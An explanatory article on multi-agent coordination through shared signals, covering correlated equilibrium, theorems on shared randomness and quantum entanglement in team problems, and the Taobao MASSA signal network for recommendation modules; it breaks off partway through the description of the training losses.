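# Coordinating Independent Agents Through a Shared Signal Network

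## Independent agents, shared signals and correlated equilibrium

Multi-agent coordination is the problem of getting several separate decision-makers, called agents, to choose actions that fit together. The agents may be people, firms, robots or software. They can coordinate by communicating with one another, but this takes time and bandwidth, and some systems have no channel between agents. Another method is to give each agent a signal from a common source, without any communication between agents. A *signal network* is a shared neural network that takes a description of the whole situation as input and computes one such signal for each agent. Engineers built one in 2020 for the product modules on the web pages of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. The underlying idea comes from game theory, where the economist Robert Aumann worked it out in 1974.

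### Two cars at a crossing

Two cars reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment, and each driver can stop or go. In the university lecture slides *Correlated Equilibria*, Roth (2025) assigns payoffs to these choices. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and each loses 100 if both go. A fair and safe arrangement would have each driver go half of the time while the other stops.

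Drivers who choose independently cannot produce this pattern, whatever probabilities they use. Let the first driver go with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. Independence means that the probabilities multiply, so the arrangement requires

$$p(1-q)=\tfrac12,\qquad (1-p)q=\tfrac12,\qquad pq=0.$$

The last equation forces $p=0$ or $q=0$. But $p=0$ makes the first expression zero, and $q=0$ makes the second one zero, so the equations have no solution.

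The drivers can still get part of what they want. With $p=1$ and $q=0$ they never crash, but the same driver always waits. If both go with the same probability $p$, exactly one of them goes with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is at most one half, and at that maximum they crash a quarter of the time. In the solution Roth derives for selfish, independent drivers who fear a crash, each has an expected payoff of zero and stops with probability 100/101, so both wait at the crossing about 98% of the time.

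A traffic light solves this problem. If it gives each road green half of the time while the other has red, each driver expects 1/2 and nobody crashes. Each driver also has an incentive to obey. A driver facing red can infer that the other has green and will go, and so would lose 100 by going. A driver facing green would give up a payoff of 1 by stopping. The light can run on a timer and carry no information about the traffic, because the drivers only need an event that they can both base their choices on.

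### Policies that factorise

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) surveys reinforcement learning for teams of agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error. In the survey, the *state* is the true condition of the environment, which each agent observes only partially. The *global state* that a signal network takes as input describes the whole situation but may omit things that individual agents know. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action an agent might take, given what it has observed. A *joint policy* gives the probability of each combination of the agents' actions in each situation.

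When every agent follows its own policy and receives nothing from outside, the joint policy is a product:

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_n\mid h_1,\dots,h_n)=\prod_{i}\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the action of agent $i$ and $h_i$ is the history of what it has observed and done. This is a *factorised joint policy*: given what the agents have observed, their actions are statistically independent. The expression $p(1-q)$ at the crossing is the smallest example.

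A signal changes what the agents condition on. Suppose a device draws signals $z=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ with probability $P(z\mid s)$ when the global state is $s$, and agent $i$ receives $z_i$. Averaged over the signals, the joint policy becomes

$$\pi(a\mid s,h)=\sum_z P(z\mid s)\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i,z_i).$$

Each term in the sum is a product because the agents act independently once the signal is fixed, but the sum itself is usually not a product. For the traffic light, the sum has two terms, one for "go, stop" and one for "stop, go", each with weight one half. They add up to the distribution that no choice of $p$ and $q$ could produce.

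Most cooperative reinforcement learning does without such a signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *centralised training with decentralised execution* as the dominant cooperative approach. Training may use information from all the agents, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own information. In a common version, each agent has an *actor*, the network that holds its policy, and a *critic* network estimates future reward. The critic may take the global state and every agent's actions as input. Training shifts each actor towards actions for which the critic predicts high reward, and engineers discard the critic after training.

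Agents trained with an all-seeing critic still act in a decentralised way. Amato points out that the critic estimates the value of the agents' separate policies, and that those policies remain factorised when the agents act. Such training could teach two drivers the convention that the car from the north goes first, but it does not give them a shared signal, such as a traffic light, to follow at the crossing.

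At the other extreme, a single policy could choose the whole combination of actions at every step. It could correlate them freely, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million. A signal network lies between the two. Its agents keep their separate actors, and the network keeps running while they act. It serves as a *coordinator* that sees the global state and sends signals but takes no action in the environment. This requires a one-way channel to every agent, which strictly decentralised execution does not need. The channel is not always worthwhile. Amato notes that when all agents see the full state, a plan that assigns a combination of actions to each state splits trivially into one plan per agent, and for such a plan a signal would only repeat what the agents already know.

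### Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium

An engineer can program software to follow a signal, but drivers and firms have their own interests and will follow one only if they benefit. The standard test of stability among such players is whether their strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Players may randomise, but they do so independently, so the probability of any joint action is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions.

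Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, let players base their choices on outside events that need not be independent of one another. The version now in general use comes from Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. A chance device draws a combination of actions from a distribution that all the players know, and privately suggests to each player its own part. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by disobeying, given that the others obey. In symbols, write $p(a_i,a_{-i})$ for the probability that the device suggests $a_i$ to player $i$ and $a_{-i}$ to the rest, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. Then for every player $i$, every suggested action $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$,

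$$\sum_{a_{-i}}p(a_i,a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\bigr]\;\ge\;0.$$

These inequalities are the *obedience constraints*. Dividing one by the total probability that player $i$ hears $a_i$ turns the sum into the player's expected gain from obeying, given that suggestion. A suggestion is thus also evidence about what the others have heard, as a red light is evidence that the other road has green.

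The constraints are linear in the probabilities $p$, so a computer can find the best correlated equilibrium by linear programming, the standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Every Nash equilibrium also satisfies the constraints, so every finite game has at least one correlated equilibrium.

Aumann uses a prisoner's dilemma to distinguish correlating players' actions from getting the players to go along. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 6 and leaves the other with 0. If they toss a coin to decide who defects, each expects 3, compared with at most about 2.33 if they choose independently and both defect with the same probability. Yet the coin toss is not a correlated equilibrium, because the player assigned to cooperate gets 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting.

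This conflict disappears in a *team problem*, where all agents share one payoff though they may know different things. If the coordinator recommends the combination of actions that maximises the shared payoff given the global state, an agent can raise that payoff by deviating alone only if it knows something the global state omits. Such a deviation benefits the whole team, and the problem is that the coordinator lacked that information.

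### The game of chicken, worked through

Two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. Aumann uses the following payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria without randomness, in which one player dares and the other yields, and a third in which both players randomize. If the other player yields with probability $y$, yielding gives an expected payoff of $6y+2(1-y)$ and daring gives $7y$. A player is willing to randomize only if the two are equal, so $y=2/3$ and the expected payoff is 14/3, or about 4.67. Each player independently dares with probability 1/3, so they crash with probability 1/9.

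Now suppose a device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability one third, and privately suggests to each player its action in that outcome. A player who hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "yield", so obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6. A player who hears "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either word. Obeying then gives an expected payoff of $\tfrac12\cdot6+\tfrac12\cdot2=4$, while daring gives $\tfrac12\cdot7+\tfrac12\cdot0=3.5$. Both players therefore obey, and each has an expected payoff of 5 before hearing a suggestion.

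The device need not name actions. Forges and Ray (2024) retell Aumann's original example in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a review that shares its title with the 1974 paper. In the example, the same four payoffs are part of a larger game with three actions for each player. A device draws A, B or C with equal probability. The first player learns only whether A came up, and the second only whether C did. The first takes the daring action on A, the second takes it on C, and each yields otherwise. Each player's expected payoff is again 5. Any correlated equilibrium that uses arbitrary signals has a counterpart that uses recommended actions and gives the same distribution of actions, so theorists can work with recommendations even where real agents receive numbers that they must learn to interpret.

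The highest combined payoff a device can achieve is 10.5, an average of 5.25 per player. Let $x$ be the probability that it suggests yielding to both players, and $m$ the combined probability of the two outcomes in which exactly one player dares. The players' payoffs then sum to $12x+9m$. The row player will obey a suggestion to yield only if $x$ is at most twice the probability of "row yields, column dares". The same condition holds for the column player with the roles reversed. Adding the two conditions gives $x\le m$, and since $x+m\le1$, $x$ is at most one half. The total equals $9(x+m)+3x$, so it is at most $9+1.5=10.5$. A device reaches this bound if it suggests yielding to both players half of the time and each of the one-sided outcomes a quarter of the time.

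| Arrangement | Both yield | Each one-sided outcome | Crash | Payoff each | Do players obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mixing (Nash) | 4/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 | no device |
| Device with equal thirds | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5 | yes |
| Best device | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.25 | yes, just |
| Always "yield" to both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | no |

Both players would prefer 6 each, but no device can recommend that outcome every time, because a player who hears "yield" would then be certain that the other is yielding too, and would dare for 7. The best device recommends that both yield as often as possible without making it better to dare after hearing "yield". A player who hears "yield" then believes the other will yield with probability two-thirds, and both actions have an expected payoff of 14/3. The device with equal thirds has a lower expected payoff, but a player who hears "yield" expects half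 a point more from obeying than from daring. That margin would matter if players were unsure of the probabilities or of one another.

Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), in *On the Value of Correlation*, name the two gaps in this table. The *mediation value* is the best total payoff in a correlated equilibrium divided by the best total in a Nash equilibrium, which is 10.5/9.33, or 1.125, for this game. The *enforcement value* is the best total of any kind divided by the best correlated one, which is 12/10.5, or about 1.14. They prove that the mediation value never exceeds 4/3 when two players have two actions each and payoffs are not negative. With a third player, or a third action for one of the two, it has no upper limit. The enforcement value has no upper limit even in the smallest games, as versions of the prisoner's dilemma show.

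All of this assumes that players can change their minds after hearing the suggestion. If they must decide beforehand whether to let the device choose for them, a weaker condition applies, called *coarse correlated equilibrium*. Obeying must then be best on average, but not necessarily after every suggestion. Forges and Ray give a game in which such commitment gives each player a payoff of 4, while the only correlated equilibrium gives 3. Commitment does not help in chicken, because the weaker condition and the obedience constraints are equivalent when each player has two actions.

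### Common or per-agent, with or without the state

The devices above differ in which agents see each signal. All agents see a *common signal*, while a *per-agent signal* is meant for one agent and the others need not see it. The traffic light is in effect common, since each driver can work out the other's colour. The chicken devices depend on privacy. A common signal gives every player the same information, so their play after it must be a Nash equilibrium. The three Nash equilibria in this game of chicken have average payoffs per player of 4.5, 4.5 and 4.67, so no common signal can raise the average above 4.67. Private suggestions reach 5.25 because a player who hears "yield" cannot tell whether the other is about to dare.

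Privacy does not always bring such a gain. In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) chose payoffs for the game of chicken so that two devices would give each player the same average payoff of 14. One was a public lottery between the two one-sided equilibria, and the other privately recommended actions from three equally likely outcomes. Participants followed most recommendations from either device. In a team problem, where agents share a goal, no agent needs to be kept uncertain about the others' instructions, so a common signal that lists every agent's instruction can do whatever separate signals do. Separate signals may still be shorter and easier for each agent to use.

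Signals also differ in what information they carry. A *state-independent signal*, such as a coin toss or a clock, carries no information about the situation the agents face. Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, suggest using a radio broadcast or the decimal part of a stock price. They apply the idea to two transmitters that share one radio channel, a game with the same structure as the crossing. A transmitter gets 1 if it transmits alone and 0 if it stays silent, and both get a negative payoff if they collide. The agents give the signal a meaning by learning a different action for each of its values.

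A *state-dependent signal* is computed from the global state, so it can carry information that an agent does not observe. Suppose a prize lies to the left or to the right with equal probability, and two teammates who cannot see it win only if both go to the correct side. If both always go left, they win half of the time. If both follow a coin toss that they can both see, they still win half of the time. A signal computed from the prize's location lets them win every time. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, study self-interested players in a setting where a designer chooses what the players learn but cannot force their actions. The obedience constraints still apply, but each player's expected payoff is now averaged over the possible states as well as the other players' actions.

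The two distinctions cut across each other.

| | State-independent | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | a clock or coin toss that all can see | a public forecast computed from current conditions |
| **Per-agent** | the private suggestions in chicken | Taobao's signal network |

*Message passing* differs from all four because the agents send one another information about what they observe or intend while they act, which can include facts that no coordinator has. A signal computed only from the global state cannot convey an observation that the state leaves out, however large the network that computes it. In the radio problem, Cigler and Faltings report that fully decentralised schemes such as ALOHA, in which devices transmit at random, get about 37% of transmissions through. Schemes in which the devices negotiate can come close to 100%, but the messages use up part of the gain.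 A *communication equilibrium*, one of the extensions that Forges and Ray review, is a mixed arrangement in which players first report what they know to a mediator, who then sends back recommendations.

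## What proofs say a shared signal can and cannot add

At the crossing, a traffic light gives the two drivers the same total payoff as a fixed rule that the car from the north goes first. The light makes the outcome fair, but it adds nothing for a team that counts only the total. In team problems generally, if a signal carries no information about the situation, some fixed plan does just as well without it, unless agents forget or cannot tell themselves apart.

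### Why a fixed plan does as well as a coin toss

Meshram (2021), in *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games*, proves this for teams whose members each act once on their own observation. Suppose agent $i$ observes $o_i$, receives the signal $z_i$ and acts by the rule $a_i=g_i(o_i,z_i)$. Let $V(z)$ be the team's expected payoff when the signals take the particular values $z=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$. The signals carry no information about the situation, so every situation is as likely after one value of $z$ as after another. $V(z)$ is therefore also the payoff of a plan without any signal, in which each agent always acts as though it had received $z_i$. The team's overall payoff is the average of these, and an average cannot exceed its largest term:

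$$\sum_z P(z)\,V(z)\;\le\;\max_z V(z).$$

The agents can pick the best value in advance, act as if it always arrived, and do without the device. Private dice are no more useful than a shared coin, because each agent's dice can count as part of $z$.

Deshpande and Kulkarni (2022) make the argument geometrically in *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control*. The joint policies that agents can produce with shared randomness form a many-sided solid whose corners are the fixed plans. Expected cost is linear on this solid, so it reaches its minimum at a corner. The traffic light lies halfway between two corners, "north goes" and "north waits", so its total payoff is the average of theirs.

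The theorem compares the best plan with a signal to the best plan without one. It does not address how hard either plan is to find, and a team that learns by trial and error may get stuck on a poor plan that a signal would have helped it leave. It also does not address how a signal changes the range of possible behaviour. When all agents observe the global state, a common signal lets separate policies reproduce any centralised joint policy.

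In *Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals*, Brandenburger and La Mura (2014) extend the result to teams whose members act in sequence, so that one member's action can affect what the next one faces. They treat the team as a single decision-maker with *imperfect recall*, because an agent that does not know what a teammate has seen is like a person who has forgotten it. Forgetting makes coin tosses useful only when the decision-maker can face the same decision twice without knowing which time it is. A fixed plan must then give the same answer both times, but a signal can take a different value each time, so the answer can change.

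Suppose two agents with no memory and no clock choose left or right in every round. They score if both choose the same side and both chose the other side in the round before. If each agent always makes the same choice, they never score. If each tosses its own fair coin, they score in one round out of eight, and with a shared coin they score in one out of two. With a single bit of memory each, they could alternate sides together and score in every round after the first. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, add a shared source of randomness to help agents with limited memory coordinate. They also prove that agents with some larger, still finite, memory can do at least as well without it.

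### When a signal carries information

The proof fails for a state-dependent signal. When such a signal takes the value $z$, some situations become more likely than before, so the agents cannot get $V(z)` by pretending that $z$ had arrived. In the hidden-prize example, going left is worth 1 when the signal indicates that the prize is on the left, but going left every time is worth only 1/2. Brandenburger and La Mura use an example with the same structure and the same two payoffs to show why their theorem needs the signal to be independent of the situation.

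A team that chooses its plan well never loses by receiving such a signal, because its members can ignore it. Meshram proves the corresponding statement for costs. The signal can help substantially even when the agents already have some information. Suppose two agents each hold an independent measurement with mean 0 and variance 1, and must each estimate the average of the two. An agent's best estimate from its own measurement is half its value, with an expected squared error of 1/4. If a network receives both measurements and sends back their average, the error falls to zero. Meshram studies a class of such problems with quadratic costs and normally distributed observations. In symmetric cases, where both observations matter equally, replacing each agent's observation with a weighted average of the two does not raise the team's cost.

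A signal that looks purely random can also carry information. In another of Brandenburger and La Mura's examples, Ann gets a turn with probability 1/3. She can take a safe payoff of 1 for the team or pass the decision to Bob, who then earns the team 2 by going left and 0 by going right. With probability 2/3, Ann gets no turn, and Bob earns the team 2 by going right and 0 by going left. Bob cannot tell whether Ann passed or had no turn. The best plan is for Ann to take the safe payoff and Bob to go right, which gives an expected payoff of 5/3.

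Suppose each player tosses a coin at their turn, and Bob's coin lands heads exactly when Ann has already tossed hers. If Ann always passes and Bob goes left on heads and right on tails, the team gets 2 every time. Bob learns from his coin whether Ann had a turn, even though nobody sent a message. Brandenburger and La Mura exclude such devices by requiring that the odds of each coin stay the same whichever other coins the players toss. With ordinary coins that meet this requirement, the best payoff is again 5/3.

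### Where correlation alone still helps

The averaging argument also requires the agents to share one payoff. In the game of chicken, total payoff is highest when the signal is "yield" for both players. But if it were always "yield" for both, each player would dare, knowing the other had been told to yield. A player told to yield has reason to obey only if the other may have been told to dare.

A team that faces an opponent has a different reason to randomise. Suppose two teammates and an opponent each choose left or right, and the team scores 1 if the teammates choose the same side and the opponent chooses the other. The opponent knows the team's plan but not the results of its coin tosses. A fixed plan then scores 0. If the teammates toss separate coins, the best average score they can guarantee is 1/4, because they match half of the time and the opponent guesses the matched side in half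 of those cases. If they share a coin that the opponent cannot see, they always match and can guarantee an average of 1/2. Against either move by the opponent, some fixed plan would score more than the shared coin, but the plan depends on the move.

Meshram shows that state-independent randomness benefits neither side in a *zero-sum* contest, where one team's gain is the other's loss, if the contest has a *saddle point*. A saddle point is a pair of fixed plans from which neither team can gain by changing only its own. The example above has none, because the opponent always wants to move to the teammates' side and the teammates always want to move away.

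Identical agents that cannot tell themselves apart face another problem, because they must all follow the same rule. Brandenburger and La Mura describe a task with two steps and two workers, each of whom acts once without knowing whether the other has already acted. The team gets 4 if the steps come in the right order, 1 if both workers do the first step, and 0 if the worker who acts first does the second step. Treated as one forgetful decision-maker, the team faces the same decision twice, so the exception to their theorem applies.

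| Signals the workers receive | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One coin that both see | 1 |
| A separate fair coin each | 1.25 |
| Two coins that always land on opposite sides | 2 |

A biased coin improves on the third row. If each worker independently does the first step with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $4p(1-p)+p^2$, which peaks at 4/3 when $p=2/3$. The shared coin has no value here because identical agents with identical inputs do the same thing. The opposite coins temporarily distinguish the workers, as names would. Workers with permanent names could agree that Ann does the first step and Bob the second, and their expected payoff would also be 2 if each were equally likely to act first.

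### The prisoner's dilemma

A shared signal can help agents with conflicting interests only if obeying it is sometimes in their interest. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, it is never in a player's interest to obey a signal to cooperate, because defection is *dominant*, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other player does. Defecting gives a player 6 rather than 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects.

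The obedience constraints turn this into a short proof. Write $p(C,C)$ for the probability that the device recommends cooperation to both players, and $p(C,D)$ for the probability that it recommends cooperation to the first and defection to the second. The first player obeys a recommendation to cooperate only if

$$p(C,C)\,(2-6)+p(C,D)\,(0-1)\;\ge\;0.$$

Both terms are zero or negative, so both probabilities must be zero. The same holds for the second player, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to defect every time.

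A state-dependent signal does no better if defection is dominant in every state, because the extra terms it adds to the constraint are all zero or negative. Asking players to commit beforehand to following the signal does not help either, because a player who refuses and always defects loses nothing when the signal would have recommended defection and gains when it would have recommended cooperation. To make mutual cooperation stable, someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by adding a penalty of more than 4 for defecting.

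### Two private bits

In a team problem, where nobody wants to disobey, the limit on a signal is what it can tell the agents. Suppose two agents each hold a private fair bit, a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and the bits are independent. Each must name the other's bit, and the team scores only if both are right. Let $X$ be the first agent's bit and $Y$ the second's, and let $a$ and $b$ be their answers. If the signal carries no information about the bits, nothing the first agent knows is evidence about $Y$, so its answer is right exactly half of the time. The two agents cannot both be right more often than one of them is:

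$$P(a=Y\ \text{and}\ b=X)\;\le\;P(a=Y)\;=\;\tfrac12.$$

The proof covers common and per-agent signals of any complexity. The agents can reach 1/2 without a signal if each names its own bit, since both are then right whenever the bits are equal. Independent guesses would both be right only a quarter of the time. Coordination improves on this by making the agents right on the same occasions, since it cannot make either agent right more often.

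Physicists call a version of this game for any number of players "guess your neighbour's input". The players stand in a ring, and each must name the bit of the player on its right. In *Guess your neighbour's input*, Almeida, Bancal and colleagues (2010) derive the best winning probability for every distribution of the bits. With $n$ independent fair bits it is $1/2^{\,n-1}$, or 1 in 512 for ten players, and the players again reach it by each naming their own bit.

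A network with access to both bits can raise the two agents' score to 1 by sending each agent the other's bit. It can also broadcast one bit indicating whether the two are equal, from which each agent can work out the other's bit. Direct messages achieve the same score if each agent sends its bit to the other. A message in only one direction is not enough, because the sender still has to guess. For the same reason, a network with access to only one of the bits cannot achieve a score above 1/2, although it can make one agent right every time.

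These results are instances of a general limit. In a team problem, no signal that a network computes from a global state $s$, even with added randomness, can do better than showing $s$ to every agent. Agents who saw $s$ and shared the same randomness could compute all the signals themselves, so they would do at least as well. By the theorem on state-independent signals, they could then drop the randomness without loss. If $s$ omits the private bits, showing it to both agents still leaves them at 1/2.

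The bits also have to reach the network. Dhingra and Kulkarni (2024), in *Revisiting Common Randomness, No-signaling and Information Structure in Decentralized Control*, ask where the communication takes place when a device's output depends on what both agents have observed. The agents might report their observations to the device, which then replies. They never address each other, but each has a two-way link to a mediator, and Dhingra and Kulkarni lean towards counting these reports as communication. Alternatively, the device might have its own channel to the environment, such as a camera above a crossing. Dhingra and Kulkarni point out that it might as well then tell each agent its part of the best joint action, and the problem is hardly decentralised any more.

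On this view, using a signal network to share the private bits does not by itself reduce communication. The agents must send two bits to the network and it must send at least one back, whereas they could exchange two bits directly. The network has an advantage when the relevant information is already in one place for other reasons, or when links to a centre require fewer resources than links between agents.

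### What quantum entanglement changes

Shared randomness does not exhaust what agents can do without communicating. In the CHSH game, which takes its name from the initials of four physicists, a referee sends each of two players a random bit and each replies with a bit. They win if their replies match, except when both have received a 1, in which case their replies must differ. Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the first player's planned replies to 0 and 1, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ the second player's. To win every time they would need

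$$a_0=b_0,\qquad a_0=b_1,\qquad a_1=b_0,\qquad a_1\ne b_1.$$

The first three conditions make all four replies equal, which contradicts the last. A fixed plan therefore wins with probability at most 0.75, and shared randomness cannot improve on that. Players who share quantum entanglement can win with probability $\cos^2(\pi/8)$, or about 0.854.

To do so, they prepare a pair of particles together before the game and take one each. Each player then measures its particle in one of two ways, depending on the bit it received, and bases its reply on the result. The averaging proof does not apply because it requires fixing the signal's value before working out what the agents do. Here the signal is a measurement result, and each player chooses its measurement only after seeing its bit. Brandenburger and La Mura explain that there may be no single probability distribution that covers the results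 of all the measurements the players might have made.

Entanglement carries no message, because the probabilities of one player's results don't depend on what the other player measures. In the game of private bits, each agent would therefore still be right half of the time, and the limit would remain 1/2. Almeida and colleagues prove that entanglement gives no advantage in their game for any number of players or any distribution of the bits.

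Shared randomness cannot produce every joint policy that passes no messages between agents, meaning every policy in which each agent's action, taken alone, depends only on that agent's own observation. Control theorists knew this before engineers took an interest in entanglement. Anantharam and Borkar (2007), in *Common randomness and distributed control*, gave an example in which two agents each observe a bit and choose one of three actions. Each agent's choice is uniformly random on its own, but it determines the other's through a matching that depends on both bits. No fixed plan fits all four matchings, so no mixture of fixed plans does either.

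Their example belongs to the wider class of *no-signalling* policies, some of which even entangled particles cannot produce. It does not itself involve entanglement. Dhingra and Kulkarni construct a smaller example with two actions per agent, and show that the agents can produce it by combining shared randomness with a message from one to the other. An observer who sees only the statistics of the agents' actions therefore cannot always tell whether they have communicated.

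An advantage from entanglement can persist when agents act repeatedly. Anantharam (2024) shows this with a three-by-three grid in *Quantum advantage in decentralized control of POMDPs*. In each round, one agent learns a row number and the other a column number, and each fills its line with 1s and −1s. The row's entries must multiply to 1 and the column's to −1. The team gains 1 if both agents put the same number in the cell where the lines cross, and loses 1 otherwise. No completed grid can satisfy these rules in every row and column, because the product of all nine cells would be 1 counted by rows and −1 by columns. Any fixed plan must therefore fail for at least one of the nine combinations of row and column. If each combination comes up with probability greater than $\delta$ in every round, the long-run average reward with shared randomness is at most $1-2\delta$. With fresh entangled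 particles in each round, the average is 1.

The advantage can also disappear over time. Anantharam changes the example so that the row and column numbers follow a fixed cycle through the nine combinations. If the starting combination is random, entanglement raises the expected reward in the first round from at most 7/9 to 1. But within two steps, each agent can work out the other's number from the sequence of its own numbers, so from then on both can fill in the shared cell correctly without a quantum device.

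Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to discover such strategies from experience. One part of their system draws correlated advice according to the rules of quantum measurement, and each agent has a separate actor that uses its own piece of advice. In the CHSH game, all the training runs with a bonus for random behaviour beat the limit of 3/4. Three of the runs without the bonus got stuck at that limit, probably because a fixed plan reaches it and no small change to the plan improves the result.

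They also simulated two routers that send customers to servers. Each router knows how long its own customer will take but not the other's. Idle servers work on a background task and become more efficient the longer they go without interruption, so the routers must trade background output against waiting times. At most levels of background output, the learned policies that used entanglement produced shorter waits than the best known policies that used shared randomness. The simulation left out practical difficulties such as imperfectly prepared particles.

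It is unclear how often entanglement would help in practice. Deshpande and Kulkarni studied two agents who jointly estimate a hidden bit from noisy observations. Entanglement reduced their error only if the observations were informative enough, and the benefit vanished when one agent was much better informed than the other.

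## How the Taobao signal network works

A page on the Taobao shopping site can contain several *modules*, boxes that each recommend a certain kind of product, such as flash-sale items, the day's best deals or best sellers. Each module has its own pool of candidate products and usually its own team of engineers, who tune its ranking without regard to the rest of the page. He, An and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Collaborate in Multi-Module Recommendation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning without Communication* that the modules therefore compete for the same user's attention and repeat one another's products. In their examples, phones appear in all three modules on one page, and two modules on another page recommend an Apple Pencil.

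The modules on a page cannot coordinate directly, because they all rank their products at the same time, in real time, and have no channel for messages. Earlier multi-agent recommenders had an easier task because they coordinated different pages. A user visits pages one after another, so the agent behind one page can send a message to the agent behind the next.

He and colleagues therefore added a signal network. The whole system, Multi-Agent Soft Signal-Actor (MASSA), had the best overall scores in their tests on logged clicks and in a simulator.

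### State, action and objective

The state $s$ describes the user. It contains fixed features such as age, gender and address, and a history listing the product, seller and category for each of the user's last 50 clicks. Zeros pad shorter histories. The state contains nothing about the products the modules currently offer.

A module's action is a list of 118 weights, one for each number in the system's numerical description of a product. The module scores a product by multiplying each weight by the matching number and adding up the results:

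$$\text{score}=\sum_{j=1}^{118}a^i_j\,e_j,$$

where $a^i$ is the action of module $i$ and $e$ describes the product. Suppose there were only two numbers, the size of the discount and whether the product is a phone. With weights of 2 and −1, a half-price phone would score $2(0.5)-1=0$ and a half-price kettle would score 1, so the kettle would rank higher. The real numbers come out of training and need not have such plain meanings.

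The page shows the top three products from each module. The user can open a module to see its full list, or refresh the page, which makes every module rank its products again. A clicked product replaces the oldest one in the user's history, so the modules' rankings affect the states they receive later.

The reward $r^i_t$ is the number of clicks that module $i$ receives in round $t$. The stated objective is the discounted total over all modules,

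$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r^i_t,\qquad \gamma=0.99,$$

so a click ten rounds from now counts for about 0.90 of a click today. On paper, this is a team problem: a click is worth the same whichever module gets it.

### The networks

Every network in the system first compresses the user's data into a shorter list of numbers, called an *embedding*. It turns each past click into a vector $h_k$, and a small *attention* network gives each click a weight $w_k$ according to its relevance. The weights add up to 1, and the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k h_k$ represents the whole history. The network then attaches the embedding of the fixed features to this sum. Each actor, each critic and the signal network has its own parameters for these steps, so two modules can learn to weight the same click differently.

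The signal network $\Phi$ takes the state and outputs a mean $\mu^i$ and a spread $\sigma^i$ for each number in each module's signal. A signal has 64 numbers, so for the two modules in the experiments the network outputs 256 values. The system then draws each module's signal $\phi^i$ from the normal distribution with these means and spreads.

Module $i$'s actor takes the state and its own signal, and outputs a mean and a spread for each of its 118 weights, from which the system draws the action. In their introduction, He and colleagues write that agents act "solely on the basis of their signals", but in their equations and their algorithm every actor also receives the state. Each actor therefore has all the information that the signal network has, and doesn't depend on its signal for information about the user.

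The critics operate only during training. Module $i$'s critic estimates $Q^i(s,a)$, the module's future reward when the user is in state $s$ and the modules take the actions $a=(a^1,\dots,a^N)$. It needs all the actions because a user's response to one module can depend on what the other modules show.

| Network | Input | Output | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal network, one for all modules | State | Distribution of each module's signal | High average of the modules' critic estimates, with varied signals |
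| Actor, one per module | State and own signal | Distribution of own ranking weights | High estimate from own critic, with varied actions |
| Critic, one per module | State and all actions | Estimate of own module's future reward | Accurate estimates |

### The losses

Training adjusts each network to reduce a number called its *loss*. He and colleagues take most of the losses from *soft actor-critic*, a reinforcement learning method that rewards an agent for varying its actions as well as for doing well. The method measures variety by *entropy*, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the action the agent takes. Entropy is high when the agent spreads its choices widely.

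Each module has a value network $V^i(s)$, which estimates how well the module will do from state $s$ before it has chosen an action. Its loss is the squared gap between this estimate and the critic's estimate with the entropy bonus:

$$J_V^i=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac12\bigl(V^i(s)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q^i(s,a)-\log\pi^i(a^i\mid s,\phi^i)\bigr]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The critic learns from what happened next. If module $i$ received reward $r^i$ and the user moved to state $s'$, the critic's loss is

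$$J_Q^i=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac12\bigl(Q^i(s,a)-r^i-\gamma\hat V^i(s')\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $\hat V^i$ is a slowly updated copy of the value network, which keeps the critic's training target stable from step to step. Each module also trains two versions of its critic and uses the lower of their estimates, which reduces variance and overfitting.

The actor's loss falls when its own critic's estimate rises and when its actions become more varied:

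$$J_\pi^i=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\pi^i(a^i\mid s,\phi^i)-Q^i(s,a^{-i},a^i)\bigr],$$

where $a^{-i}$ stands for the other modules' actions. The signal network's loss has the same form, averaged over the modules, with a weight $\alpha$ on the entropy of the signals:

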